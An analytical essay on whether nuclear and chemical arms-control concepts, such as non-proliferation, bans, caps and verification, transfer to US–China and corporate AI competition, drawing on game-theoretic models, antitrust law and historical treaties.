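# Do Arms-Control Concepts Apply to AI? Nuclear and Chemical Weapons Regimes and an Economic and Cognitive Race

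## What arms control is and what it is being asked to do for AI

Arms control is cooperation between potential enemies to limit the development, possession or use of weapons. Rulers tried to restrict poison and the crossbow centuries ago, but the modern theory dates from about 1960, when the United States and the Soviet Union were building nuclear arsenals able to destroy each other's cities. Over the following decades those two governments, and later most others, signed treaties and set up inspectorates and hotlines to keep military rivalry from ending in war. Officials and researchers now propose many of the same tools for artificial intelligence, a technology that private companies build and sell mostly for civilian use.

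Most specialists still start from the definition that the American strategists Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin gave in their 1961 book *Strategy and Arms Control*. *Defining Arms Control* (2009), a post on the specialist blog Arms Control Wonk, reprints it. Schelling and Halperin wrote that the military relation between potential enemies is "not one of pure conflict and opposition". Both sides want to avoid a war that neither intends, to hold down the costs and risks of arming, and to limit the violence if war comes. Arms control in this sense does not require a treaty or a reduction in weapons.

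Unlike disarmament, arms control did not necessarily mean fewer weapons. Americans in the 1950s treated military policy and disarmament as separate, if not opposed, subjects, according to Jervis in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, and claiming a common interest with Moscow could sound soft on communism. Schelling (2005), in *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, a reprint of a 1960 essay, argued that plans to avert surprise attack fit within a national military policy and do not renounce it.

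The reasoning depends on deterrence, which means preventing an act by making its expected result worse for the actor than refraining. Suppose each side could destroy the other's missiles in a first strike. Whoever shoots first then gains a large advantage, so in a crisis even a government that wants peace may attack because it expects to be attacked. If both sides' missiles can survive a first strike, neither has that reason to attack first. A country can therefore be safer when its enemy's weapons are harder to destroy, though Jervis notes that the early arms controllers rarely said so outright. He also sets out a standing objection that some wars come from aggressive governments rather than mutual fear, and that reassuring such a government can make war more likely.

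Schelling and Halperin were writing about military forces. Robert Bowie's looser definition, from the same years, covers agreements about military "potential" as well as existing capability. AI fits Bowie's definition more easily, since a country's chips and engineers are military potential in roughly the way its steel output once was. Donald Brennan, also writing then, added the useful condition that a control should remove more danger than it introduces.

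### Types of agreement and the main treaties

*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a study from the Washington defence think tank CNAS, sorts arms-control agreements by the stage of a weapon's life at which they apply. Some deny access to the underlying technology, some ban a weapon, some cap its numbers, and some restrict its use.

Non-proliferation aims to deny a dangerous capability to actors who do not already have it. Its main instrument is the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The treaty lets the five states that had tested nuclear weapons before 1967 keep them, but commits those states to pursue disarmament. All other members forgo nuclear weapons and gain access to civilian nuclear technology. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses accounting and inspections, known as safeguards, to check that nobody diverts civilian nuclear material to weapons.

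The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) is the clearest example of a ban. It forbids states to develop, make, hold or use chemical weapons, and its inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), visits private chemical plants as well as military sites. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned a single class of weapon, ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By June 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed 2,692 of these missiles under on-site inspection, according to the Arms Control Association, an American advocacy and research group.

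Most arms-control agreements between the superpowers have capped numbers of weapons. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced an agreement in 1972 that limited long-range missile silos to 1,054 for the United States and 1,618 for the Soviet Union but did not cap warheads. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of the same year capped missile defences. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) of 1991 allowed each side 6,000 deployed warheads under its counting rules, and New START, signed in 2010, allowed 1,550.

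Restrictions on use are older. The 1925 Geneva Gas Protocol prohibited using gas in war but not owning it. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, point out that Britain, France and the Soviet Union declared before ratifying that the protocol would stop binding them once any country broke it. The prospect of retaliation in kind restrained them.

The Partial Test Ban of 1963 does not fit neatly into this scheme. It banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed them underground. It limited an activity that states use to develop weapons, not the weapons themselves. A ceiling on the size of AI training runs would work similarly.

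Many of these agreements depend on verification, which means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party is complying. Confidence-building measures are less demanding. They are voluntary steps, such as a hotline or advance notice of a missile test, that reduce misunderstanding without limiting anyone's capabilities. Their main purpose is to prevent unintended escalation. Escalation is a step by one rival that raises the stakes or intensity of a contest and invites a stronger reply.

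Arms control agreements of any type are uncommon, according to CNAS, because rivals trust each other least when they most need an agreement. Usually they compete instead, and at its most intense this competition becomes an arms race, in which each side builds up its military forces unusually fast in response to the other.

### The regimes in 2026

Much of the nuclear arms-control structure has lapsed. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 and the INF Treaty in 2019, when, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the executive branch deemed that they no longer served national security. The United States also accused Russia of violating the INF Treaty by building a banned missile, which Russia denied.

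New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor. Russia had offered to observe the treaty's central limits informally for another year, but *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that the United States never formally answered. Russia says it will stay within the limits as long as the United States does. The Trump administration wants a wider treaty that covers all Russian nuclear weapons and addresses China's growing arsenal. China refuses to join disarmament talks at this stage, arguing that the American and Russian arsenals must shrink first. In November 2026, Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen, reaffirmed that a nuclear war must never be fought, and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks without setting a date. They announced no arms control talks, according to Reuters' *Trump,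 Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

The NPT is in a stronger legal position. It has 191 parties, and their obligations continue whatever happens at the conferences that review the treaty every five years. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) records that the 2026 conference ended on 22 May without consensus, the third in a row to do so. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, attribute the failure to disputes between a few states, including Iran and the United States. The first draft of the conference document included language on maintaining human control over nuclear weapons, which bears directly on military AI. That language was gone by the fourth and last draft.

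The CWC remains in force.

### How companies make a frontier model

A frontier model is an AI model whose general capabilities are at or near the highest available at a given time. Making one takes compute, data and algorithms. Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI models. A large training run can occupy tens of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The data are mostly text, code and images from the public internet, licensed archives and, increasingly, the output of other models. The algorithms are the model's design and training procedure.

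Training starts with a network of numbers, often hundreds of billions or more, set to random values. The training program feeds the network a passage of text, has it predict what comes next, measures the error, and shifts each number slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After trillions of predictions, the network can write fluently and holds a great deal of information about the world. Developers then train it further, rewarding it for following instructions, giving answers that human raters prefer, and solving problems whose solutions a computer can check.

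Training produces a file of numbers, the model weights, which is very expensive to create but cheap to copy. The file fits on a few ordinary drives, and anyone with a copy can run the model on far fewer chips than training required.

Private companies do nearly all of this work. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google lead in the United States, and firms such as DeepSeek and Alibaba are prominent in China. Some developers keep their weights secret and sell access over the internet. Others, including several Chinese firms, release open-weight models, which anyone can download. Governments fund research, buy the products and restrict exports of chips, but they do not own the leading models the way they own their warheads.

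The companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year competing for customers, engineers, chips and investment. Governments have attached national ambitions to the outcome. Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's latest five-year plan calls for seizing the "commanding heights" of science and technology (Lonergan 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*). Armed forces want AI for sorting intelligence, recommending targets and a lot of back-office work, so even military demand is partly for ordinary commercial abilities.

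Competition also extends to what people believe. Many people now ask chatbots questions they once took to a search engine, a newspaper or a friend, so anyone who shapes the answers has some influence over opinion. Cognitive influence here means using AI to deliberately shape what people believe, attend to or decide. It includes covert propaganda and can include a company's choices about what its chatbot recommends. Lonergan observes that China sees AI as a danger to regime and party security as well as to international security, and control over public opinion is a large part of regime security.

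### The proposals and the test for transfer

People who turn to arms control for help with AI want different things from it. By September 2026, fears of catastrophic risk to humanity had put AI at the top of the agenda for a meeting between Trump and Xi, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports a narrower worry among American and Chinese experts, that an AI system could interfere with a nuclear command network and leave a government minutes to decide whether its rival has attacked. Arms Control Today's *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (2026) calls much more broadly for governments, AI firms and security experts to shape the technology together before present choices become constraints.

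Each type of arms control has a possible AI counterpart:

| Type of limit | Weapons example | Possible AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Deny access | NPT | Restrict exports of advanced chips; keep model weights secret |
| Ban | CWC, INF Treaty | Agree not to build systems above some level of capability |
| Cap numbers | SALT, START I, New START | Limit each country's total compute |
| Restrict use | Geneva Gas Protocol | Reserve decisions on nuclear use to humans |

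Governments have so far agreed to less than most of this. In 2024 the United States and China affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed to open a communication channel for AI incidents. Lonergan argues that these arrangements are confidence-building measures and not arms control, because they do not restrain either country's AI development, change the balance between them, or include verification or enforcement. That seems right, so the September agreement is not yet evidence that the two governments would accept limits.

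Terms borrowed from arms control can hide such differences. To the IAEA, "safeguards" means accounting for nuclear material and inspecting the places that hold it. AI companies usually use the word for filters and training that make a model refuse dangerous requests. The experts' scenario of a confused nuclear alert calls for something different from both, closer to a hotline. Whether a concept transfers from weapons to AI therefore depends on whether the conditions that made it work for weapons also hold for AI, rather than on shared vocabulary.

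The SALT cap on silos shows how to apply this test. Silos are large, stay in place and take a long time to build, so each country could count the other's by satellite without sending inspectors. A cap on the number of copies of a model would meet none of those conditions, since a copy can be made quickly and satellites can't see it. A cap on large data centres might meet several of them. Whether an AI agreement passes the test depends on what it counts, so "arms control for AI" is too broad to accept or reject as a whole.

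Lamberth and Scharre expect many of the answers to be unfavourable. They compare AI to electricity, and a ban on all military AI to nineteenth-century states declaring "No industrialization". They think states could still prohibit particular uses. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, considers some of the usual obstacles overstated. It argues that armed forces absorb new technology slowly, so a rule need not keep pace with every new model. It adds that some AI testing standards are already public because AI has commercial origins, so they are easier to cite in an agreement than the details of a secret weapons programme.

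SALT and START depended on a condition that may no longer hold even for the weapons they covered, which is that only two superpowers had to agree. Perry World House doubts that a model built for two superpowers can be adapted to three nuclear peers. The United States and China lead in AI, so an agreement on frontier models might need only those two governments at first, but it would also have to bind the companies that own the models.

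## How competition through investment and markets differs from an arms race

The companies that own the leading models are spending far more on AI than the Pentagon. For 2026, Amazon plans about $220 billion of capital spending, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (EconoTimes, 2026) puts their combined forecast at $720 billion to $740 billion. That is more than three-quarters above the roughly $410 billion that Tom's Hardware says they spent in 2025.

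*Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bloomberg counted over $3 trillion in future commitments by these four firms and Oracle. About $1.3 trillion is for leases that have not begun, some of them 30 years long, and $1.9 trillion is for other orders.

Estimates of American military spending on AI are far smaller. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) cites $5 billion for AI research and development in fiscal year 2020, roughly 0.7% of the defence budget. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre put AI's share at roughly 1%. On a defence budget of $1 trillion that would be $10 billion, which the four companies spend in about five days. No plausible correction would close a gap that large, though the comparison is rough. Capital spending also pays for warehouses and ordinary cloud computing, and nobody can cleanly separate military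 AI from the systems that contain it.

### Whether the definition fits

Scharre tests AI competition against a definition that the political scientist Michael Wallace published in 1979. In Wallace's account, military spending normally grows by 4 to 5% a year after inflation. In an arms race, it grows by more than 10%, sometimes by 20 to 25%, in two or more countries at once. The growth must result from the military rivalry rather than unrelated domestic causes, and the rivals must be roughly comparable in strength. Scharre accepts that the United States and China arguably qualify as rivals of this kind, but AI competition does not meet the spending criterion.

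Corporate investment would pass the growth test several times over, but it does not meet the rest of the definition, because the money is not military and much of it is a response to domestic rivals. Microsoft builds data centres largely because Google and Amazon are building them. Scharre argued in 2021 that counting private money would enlarge the total but weaken the case for calling the competition an "arms" race, since most of that money does not go into weapons.

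Scharre's other argument rests on comparing AI to electricity, a general-purpose technology. Between 1830 and 1890, Britain and Germany more than doubled their output per person while Russia's rose by 7%, and military power followed these economic changes. On this view, the large national gains from AI will come from using it throughout the economy, and Scharre now speaks of an "adoption competition". Arms control has no tool for limiting how quickly a rival's hospitals and factories adopt a technology, and few governments would want one.

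*The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026), an essay from the University of Cambridge's Bennett School, suggests that one reason the arms-race metaphor persists is that observers project the fight between AI companies onto the countries where those companies are based. The leading companies are in something close to a zero-sum fight, in which one firm's gain in market share is another's loss. The essay argues that the metaphor does the most harm to other countries, such as Britain or Vietnam, because it presents them with a choice of sides when their actual problem is finding a secure place in supply chains that cross many borders. About two-thirds of world trade in manufactured goods consists of components. American and Soviet missile builders did not depend on a shared supply chain in this way.

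James Lewis of CEPA, a Washington think tank, notes that governments in earlier arms races could count battleships or missiles to see who was ahead. He thinks the most reliable measures for AI are company revenue and market share, which no arms-control treaty has ever limited.

Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, also object to the word "race". A race has a finish line, and they see none in AI unless the leader uses a temporary lead to conquer or permanently disable its rival. They also argue that a leader's progress helps its competitors advance. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI disclosed little about the method, but the release showed that the approach worked, and DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later. Arbel and Tokson concede that some leads last for decades, as in stealth aircraft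 and the most advanced chipmaking machines, where the advantage lies in factories and craft knowledge. They accept that AI able to improve itself might also produce a lasting lead, though they expect shortages of hardware and electricity to slow that improvement.

One part of AI competition does fit the definition of an arms race. Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, a working paper revised in November 2026, describes the drone war between Russia and Ukraine. Ukraine produced about 2.2 million drones in 2024, and forecasts for 2025 exceeded 4.5 million. By one account, about nine in ten strikes by exploding drones fail because of jamming or range. Both sides therefore have a strong reason to replace the pilot's radio link with software that finishes the attack alone. The build-up is military, fast and reciprocal, but because it is happening during a war, it is weak evidence of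 whether two countries at peace would accept limits.

### Fear as the driver

The dangers that arms control addresses may arise without an arms race in Wallace's sense. Scharre prefers the term "security dilemma", which Jervis described in 1978 as a situation in which many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. Those steps can involve any technology that a rival finds threatening. Before Germany used poison gas in the First World War, fear of French work on gas helped spur its own programme. Both armies suffered more, and neither gained a great advantage.

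Military use of commercial AI gives states plenty to fear. The American military has used Anthropic's Claude, alongside Palantir's Maven targeting system, to analyse data for operations against Iran. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) thinks press reports almost certainly exaggerate AI's role in that campaign but almost certainly frighten America's adversaries anyway. He compares the present with the years from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had the atomic bomb, and calls Chinese insecurity rational. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) reject arms control for AI altogether but also hold that states are investing because AI could greatly amplify national power.

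Officials who believe they are in a race also act as if they are. Arbel and Tokson quote the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". They argue that such talk can create the race it describes, because each country's investment looks aggressive to the other and prompts a response, which then seems to confirm that the race was real.

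This reply to the sceptics seems largely correct, and it shows a weakness in the budget test. Military budgets were a good guide to military strength when governments paid for nearly every weapon they used, but an army that can license a commercial model benefits from hundreds of billions of dollars of private investment while spending very little itself. A planner in Beijing assessing what the United States could do with AI in a war has to consider the $740 billion as well as the $10 billion. So "arms race" is a poor description of where the money goes, but the mutual fear that arms control tries to manage is present. That fear is a better argument for hotlines and advance notice than for caps, because most of what a cap would restrict is civilian.

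### When restraint pays

A simple illustration with invented numbers shows how the incentives differ. Two rivals each decide whether to race. Racing costs c and earns a commercial value v. If both race, there is a probability p of a disaster that costs each of them L. Each can then expect v − c − pL from racing, and zero if both hold back. Mutual restraint is better for both when:

**pL > v − c**

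Missiles have no customers, so v is zero. The illustration leaves out military advantage because it cancels when both sides build equally. With c = 10, the right-hand side is −10, so the inequality holds at any level of risk, even p = 0. Two governments could therefore disagree about the chance of nuclear war and still agree that a cap would save them both money.

Commercial value does not cancel out in the same way, because customers keep paying for AI even when every competitor sells it. If c = 10, v = 14 and L = 100, restraint is worthwhile only if p is above 4%. An official who puts the risk at 1% and one who puts it at 10% would then disagree about whether an agreement is worth having, even before anyone discusses inspections. Estimates of catastrophic risk from AI vary far more widely than from 1% to 10%.

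The answer also depends on whose losses count. A company cannot lose more than it owns, and most of the damage from a disaster would fall on other people. If a firm counts only a tenth of the loss L, the risk above which it prefers restraint rises from 4% to 40%. A government that is responsible for its whole population should want restraint at a much lower risk than the firms it regulates.

Investors could also be wrong about v. Ferguson considers an estimate that companies will invest $9 trillion over five years. A 10% return would require $900 billion of annual profit after energy and depreciation, which implies about $2.7 trillion of revenue. If the revenue never comes, v falls below c and, as with missiles, everyone would have been better off spending less. Capital markets may then restrain spending, whereas no superpower ever had to stop building missiles because shareholders sold.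 Stanciuc notes that the spending has already pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, and Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that worries about it helped reduce the value of the Nasdaq 100 index by $1 trillion.

Even where mutual restraint is better for both, each may still want to break it. Suppose p is 6%, and a firm that races alone takes the whole market, worth 28, while exposing both firms to the same risk. The payoffs to the firm making the choice are:

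| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm holds back** | 0 | −6 |
| **Firm races** | 12 | −2 |

Each firm does better by racing, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and end up with −2 each, although they could have had zero. This is a prisoner's dilemma. When the risk is above 18%, even a firm racing alone expects to lose. Each would then keep a pact if it trusted the other to do the same, but both would still race without that trust. An agreement in this higher-risk case mainly needs convincing evidence that the other side is complying, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma it needs penalties.

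Dasdan argues that frontier AI is plausibly a prisoner's dilemma, without claiming to have proved it, and cites a formal model by Abraham and colleagues in which the dilemma arises in only part of the range. Whether it arises depends heavily on how much a lone racer would gain. Dasdan expects network effects and scarce talent to give the first firm enormous advantages, perhaps the entire market, while Arbel and Tokson see few network effects and customers who switch easily. If rivals copied a lone racer within months and it could earn only 16 instead of 28, the temptation to cheat would disappear above a risk of 6%. DeepSeek's four-month catch-up supports Arbel and Tokson's view, but a single case from early 2025 isn't enough to settle the question.

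### Races between firms and between states

Ferguson describes two barely controlled races, one among about five companies and the other between two superpowers. Treating the racers as two identical players leaves out the race among companies, which a government could not end just by cancelling its own contracts. The nuclear powers hardly faced this difficulty. Cold War missile manufacturers also competed, but each had essentially one customer. When Washington or Moscow agreed to stop buying a missile, production stopped, and the manufacturer could not sell it to the public instead. If the American government cancelled every AI contract tomorrow, the companies would keep nearly all of their customers.

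Competition at one level can therefore undermine restraint at the other. If American firms slow down together, Chinese firms may take their customers, and a worried American government may press its own firms to speed up again. If the two governments agree to slow down, their companies still have commercial reasons to continue until domestic law stops them. Dasdan likewise argues that commercial competition and military rivalry would each drive development even if the other stopped.

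In recent American politics, the governments' race for power has helped protect the companies' race for customers from regulation. In May 2026 Trump postponed an executive order that would have set up voluntary federal review of advanced models, saying it might get in the way of America's lead over China. In June he signed a weaker version, which asks some companies to submit powerful models for review 30 days before release. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by an OpenAI co-founder and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, has raised more than $125 million while arguing that AI rules would help China. Garrison Lovely, in a book excerpt published by AI Frontiers, argues that stopping the race is entirely possible but that business interests stand in the way.

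Ferguson hopes that détente between the superpowers would also calm competition among the companies, and he is probably partly right. An agreement with China would remove the best political argument against regulating American firms. But the agreement alone would not take away the customers and investors they compete for, so they would go on competing much as before unless Congress used the opportunity to regulate them.

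### A comparison with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons

Dasdan compares AI with these weapons on eight dimensions and concludes that most of them make coordination harder for AI than for the weapons. The comparisons are one author's qualitative judgement.

| Dimension | Chemical and biological | Nuclear | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic value | Limited, mainly military | High, military | Extreme, military and economic |
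| Convergence of military and economic motives | Mainly military, large civilian industry | Mainly military, civilian power sector | Both |
| Separating civilian from military use | Limited | Limited, enrichment partly observable | Inseparable |
| Verification | Inspections for chemical, no regime for biological | Observable materials | Difficult, large-scale compute partly observable |
| Cost to reputation | High | Mixed | Low, leading brings prestige |
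| Substitutes | Conventional weapons | Partial | None |
| Barriers to entry | Moderate | Very high | High at the frontier, lower for copying |
| Time available | Decades | Decades | Possibly much less |

Reputation deserves more attention than it usually gets. A government that gives up nerve gas loses little standing and may gain some, whereas a government or company that gives up its lead in AI looks weak, and a company may also lose its best engineers.

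The count of eight overstates the case, though, because strategic value, convergence, dual use and the lack of substitutes all reflect AI's usefulness for almost everything. Some entries are also less discouraging than the overall verdict. High barriers at the frontier mean that few actors would need to agree at first, and a treaty could use the part of compute that outsiders can observe. The row on time compares different things, as Dasdan acknowledges. The historical figures measure how long treaties took, and the chemical and nuclear treaties came after somebody had used the weapons. The AI figure is a guess at the time between the first credible evidence of a dangerous capability and its deployment.

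Dasdan considers the most important barrier to be that military and economic AI cannot be separated, so limiting one would also restrict the other and greatly reduce productivity. This agrees with the restraint inequality, in which v accounted for the whole difference between missiles and AI.

### Restraint among firms

If governments are slow to act, the companies could in principle agree to hold back, but competition law makes that risky. The Sherman Act in the United States prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and the European Union has a similar rule. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agreed to delay their next models, a court might view that as a conspiracy to restrict supply.

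Good intentions are a weak defence against an antitrust charge. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a professional society of engineers that forbade its members to bid against each other on price. The society had argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court said that anyone who thinks competition itself is harmful should take the matter to Congress. An AI company defending a joint pause on safety grounds would be making much the same argument.

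Antitrust law usually allows firms to share safety research and develop common testing standards. The Defense Production Act also lets the American president approve certain voluntary agreements between companies for national defence, and gives the participants a defence against antitrust suits. But that defence does not extend to European law, and firms could rely on it for a pause in AI development only if the administration wanted one.

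A company acting alone faces none of these legal problems. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. No incident prompted the delay, and smaller-scale research continued. Anthropic also decided to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into stronger capabilities.

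*Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, models the training delay and gives a median estimate that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days. An effect this small is unsurprising, since the company's own research continues and its competitors do not wait. The announcement still counts against the strongest version of the race argument. Dasdan's paper, in a revision dated four days earlier, states that voluntary pauses fail to materialise. A leading company has now announced one under heavy competitive pressure, so firms have some room to slow down. A single firm's pause cannot slow the field much, however, and competition law discourages a joint pause by all the leading firms, which might.

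Voluntary restraint can also bring a commercial advantage. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public because of its hacking ability, but gave more than 50 large organisations access so they could fix their software. Ferguson notes that OpenAI was not included and proposed an alternative. He sees the programme as a threat to Anthropic's rivals because it showed the most important customers what the model could do. The programme could be both a safety measure and a sales strategy, but outsiders have trouble telling the two apart, which is partly why courts distrust such arrangements when several firms make them together.

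Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of the leading states and companies in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection that Perry World House and the research organisation RAND commissioned. The cartel would set standards that keep military AI recognisably different from civilian AI, for example by requiring special hardware or a cryptographic mark in military systems. It would not fix prices or slow development. Other countries would have to adopt the standards to obtain military AI from the members.

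Companies might join for selfish reasons, as they have elsewhere. American chemical firms supported the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost them $600 million a year. Timber companies accept inspection because major retailers insist on certified wood. Governments also help with enforcement, as customs services do in the Kimberley Process, which certifies diamonds. Vaynman and Volpe expect military buyers to have a similar influence on AI firms. That influence is probably weaker than they suggest, because defence is a small part of the AI market and a company could forgo defence sales more easily than a chemical firm could forgo exports.

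A cartel of this kind raises fewer competition problems than a joint pause, since it leaves firms free to build and sell as much as they like. For the same reason, it does little to reduce the risk that haste will cause a disaster. It might reduce fear between governments by making military AI easier to see. Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that some governance arrangements could entrench the leading firms and make it harder for others to enter.

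### What a limit on market dominance would count

Someone who worries more about one country or company dominating AI than about accidents might want a treaty that limits dominance directly. That treaty would need a countable measure of dominance.

AI spending is hard to add up. Stanciuc reports that each company describes its commitments differently, and that the total includes content deals with no connection to data centres. Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026) cites a Morgan Stanley analysis that found seven companies had roughly $3 trillion of AI-related commitments off their balance sheets, on top of about $770 billion in debt and lease obligations on them. A cap on capital spending would encourage firms to rent data centres instead of buying them. It would also become less restrictive over time because, by Ferguson's rule of thumb, the computing power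 a dollar buys doubles every 12 to 16 months.

Chips are physical, so they are easier to count, though counting them raises the same monitoring problems as compute limits. But owning chips is different from dominating a market. Amazon and Google rent computing power to other AI developers, including competitors, so a count by owner would attribute those developers' models to the companies that rent them the chips.

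Market share is the measure closest to what people mean by dominance, and competition authorities measure it routinely. They first have to define the market, which could be chatbots, coding tools, cloud services or all business software. Open-weight models complicate the calculation because many users pay nothing for them. Arbel and Tokson observe that the leading labs change places in performance rankings every month. Two rival states would also have no neutral limit on market share to agree on. Equal numbers of missiles can leave both countries secure, whereas every point of market share that American firms give up goes to somebody else. A government that signed such a treaty would be giving away its own companies' customers, and its trading partners might see the treaty as a plan to divide up the world market.

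Antitrust law addresses the worry about dominance better than a treaty does. Governments already have courts, investigators and legal powers to demand company records, and they can block a merger or break up a firm without another country's consent. The Bennett School calls enforcement essential because a country that depends on a few suppliers is vulnerable when one of them fails or turns hostile. But antitrust promotes competition, so a government that also fears haste cannot rely on it alone. Breaking one dominant developer into three would reduce its power but might leave three companies rushing to compete.

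Financial regulation is the more useful model for the danger of haste. Banks also profit from risks whose worst losses fall on the public, the same mismatch that puts a firm's threshold at 40% and society's at 4%. Regulators reduce this mismatch by making banks hold capital against losses and submit to examination. Compulsory insurance or liability for damage would similarly make an AI developer account for more of L. Ferguson describes American precedents in which an industry body does the technical work with the backing of a public agency. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority supervises brokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission, and after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 every American nuclear utility joined an industry institute for safe operation. Ferguson cites Andy Hall's view that such systems need independent experts, broad participation, a real penalty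 for staying out, and an outside authority to enforce their judgements.

Financial regulators also coordinate across borders without a treaty. Central banks and supervisors agree on common capital standards through a committee in Basel, and each country then writes them into its own law. The standards are not binding internationally, and governments sometimes dilute them. But the arrangement deals with both firms and countries, because national regulators control the firms while the committee reassures each country that its banks are not alone in bearing the cost. The main obstacle to a similar arrangement for AI is American policy. In its legislative framework of March 2026, the White House told Congress not to create a new federal body to regulate AI, and the existing federal centre for AI standards has a budget of $10 million, which Ferguson reckons is less than a top laboratory pays one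 senior researcher.

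## The conditions under which rivals have agreed to limit weapons

Under the Basel arrangement, each country's own regulators examine its banks, so no government has to admit a rival's inspectors. Military rivals rarely trust each other enough to rely on self-inspection. Each wants to check the other's compliance itself, but what it learns may also help it win a war. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, consider this conflict the main obstacle to limiting weapons.

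Governments spent $2.7 trillion on their armed forces in 2016, about 2.2% of world output. Coe and Vaynman ask why two rivals seldom agree to maintain the same balance of power at lower cost, when they often could. The usual explanation is that each fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman find this incomplete because it doesn't explain why a country would refuse to let the other side verify its compliance.

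They argue that an agreement needs inspections that are both transparent enough to deter cheating and secure, meaning they can't reveal so much else that the inspecting country would do better to attack or to build weapons aimed at the weaknesses it has found. Often no level of inspection meets both requirements.

### The trade-off between transparency and security

Coe and Vaynman work this out in a model where one country might arm and the other watches. A simplified version leaves out the discount on future gains. In each period a secret build-up costs k and succeeds with probability q. Success would gain the cheater G, compared with what it could expect if the agreement collapsed. The agreement saves the two countries S between them by avoiding an arms race or a war, and the watching country can offer up to all of S as a reward for compliance. Inspectors detect an unfinished build-up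 with probability d, and a finished one reveals itself. The first country then has no reason to cheat when:

**[q + d(1 − q)]S ≥ qG − k**

The left side is the reward it can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. With the invented values S = 40, G = 100 and k = 2, inspectors need to catch about 31% of unfinished attempts if a build-up has a 20% chance of success in each period, and about 92% if the chance is 40%.

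The inequality sets a minimum level of inspection, and the security requirement sets a maximum. There is a maximum because a country's prospects in a war improve as its inspectors learn more, and beyond some point it would rather fight than keep the agreement. No agreement can work when the minimum is above the maximum.

In the model, if inspections revealed only whether a country was complying, a workable agreement would always exist, however tempting it was to cheat. The inspecting country would see a build-up as soon as it began and could respond as it would have without an agreement, so signing would not leave it worse off. A weapon's power therefore doesn't put it beyond control, which counts against the common argument that AI is too powerful for states to limit.

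But the model leaves out civilian value, which strongly affects AI companies' incentives. Coe and Vaynman acknowledge the gap in a footnote about the interwar years. The great powers could have made limits on tanks easy to check by banning all motor vehicles, but that would have damaged their economies. A low cap on all AI computing would have the same drawback.

The interwar negotiations illustrate both requirements. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930, which limited large warships, had no inspectors. A battleship took years to build, usually in an open yard, and the British Admiralty expected to hear of any new one. Limits on aircraft needed inspectors because a factory making airliners could switch to bombers. Britain didn't want inspectors to discover how few military supplies it had, which a minister called the "bareness of the cupboard". France was relying on a British guarantee against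 German attack, and the guarantee would have looked worthless if the French had seen the stocks. The negotiators never agreed on limits for air or land forces.

Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. To confirm that the programmes had ended, inspectors needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the security office that had hidden the programmes. That office also protected Saddam, and the CIA, which was encouraging coups against him, had penetrated earlier inspection teams, so inspections could endanger him. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. If a government turned inspectors away from an AI laboratory, it would be just as hard to tell why.

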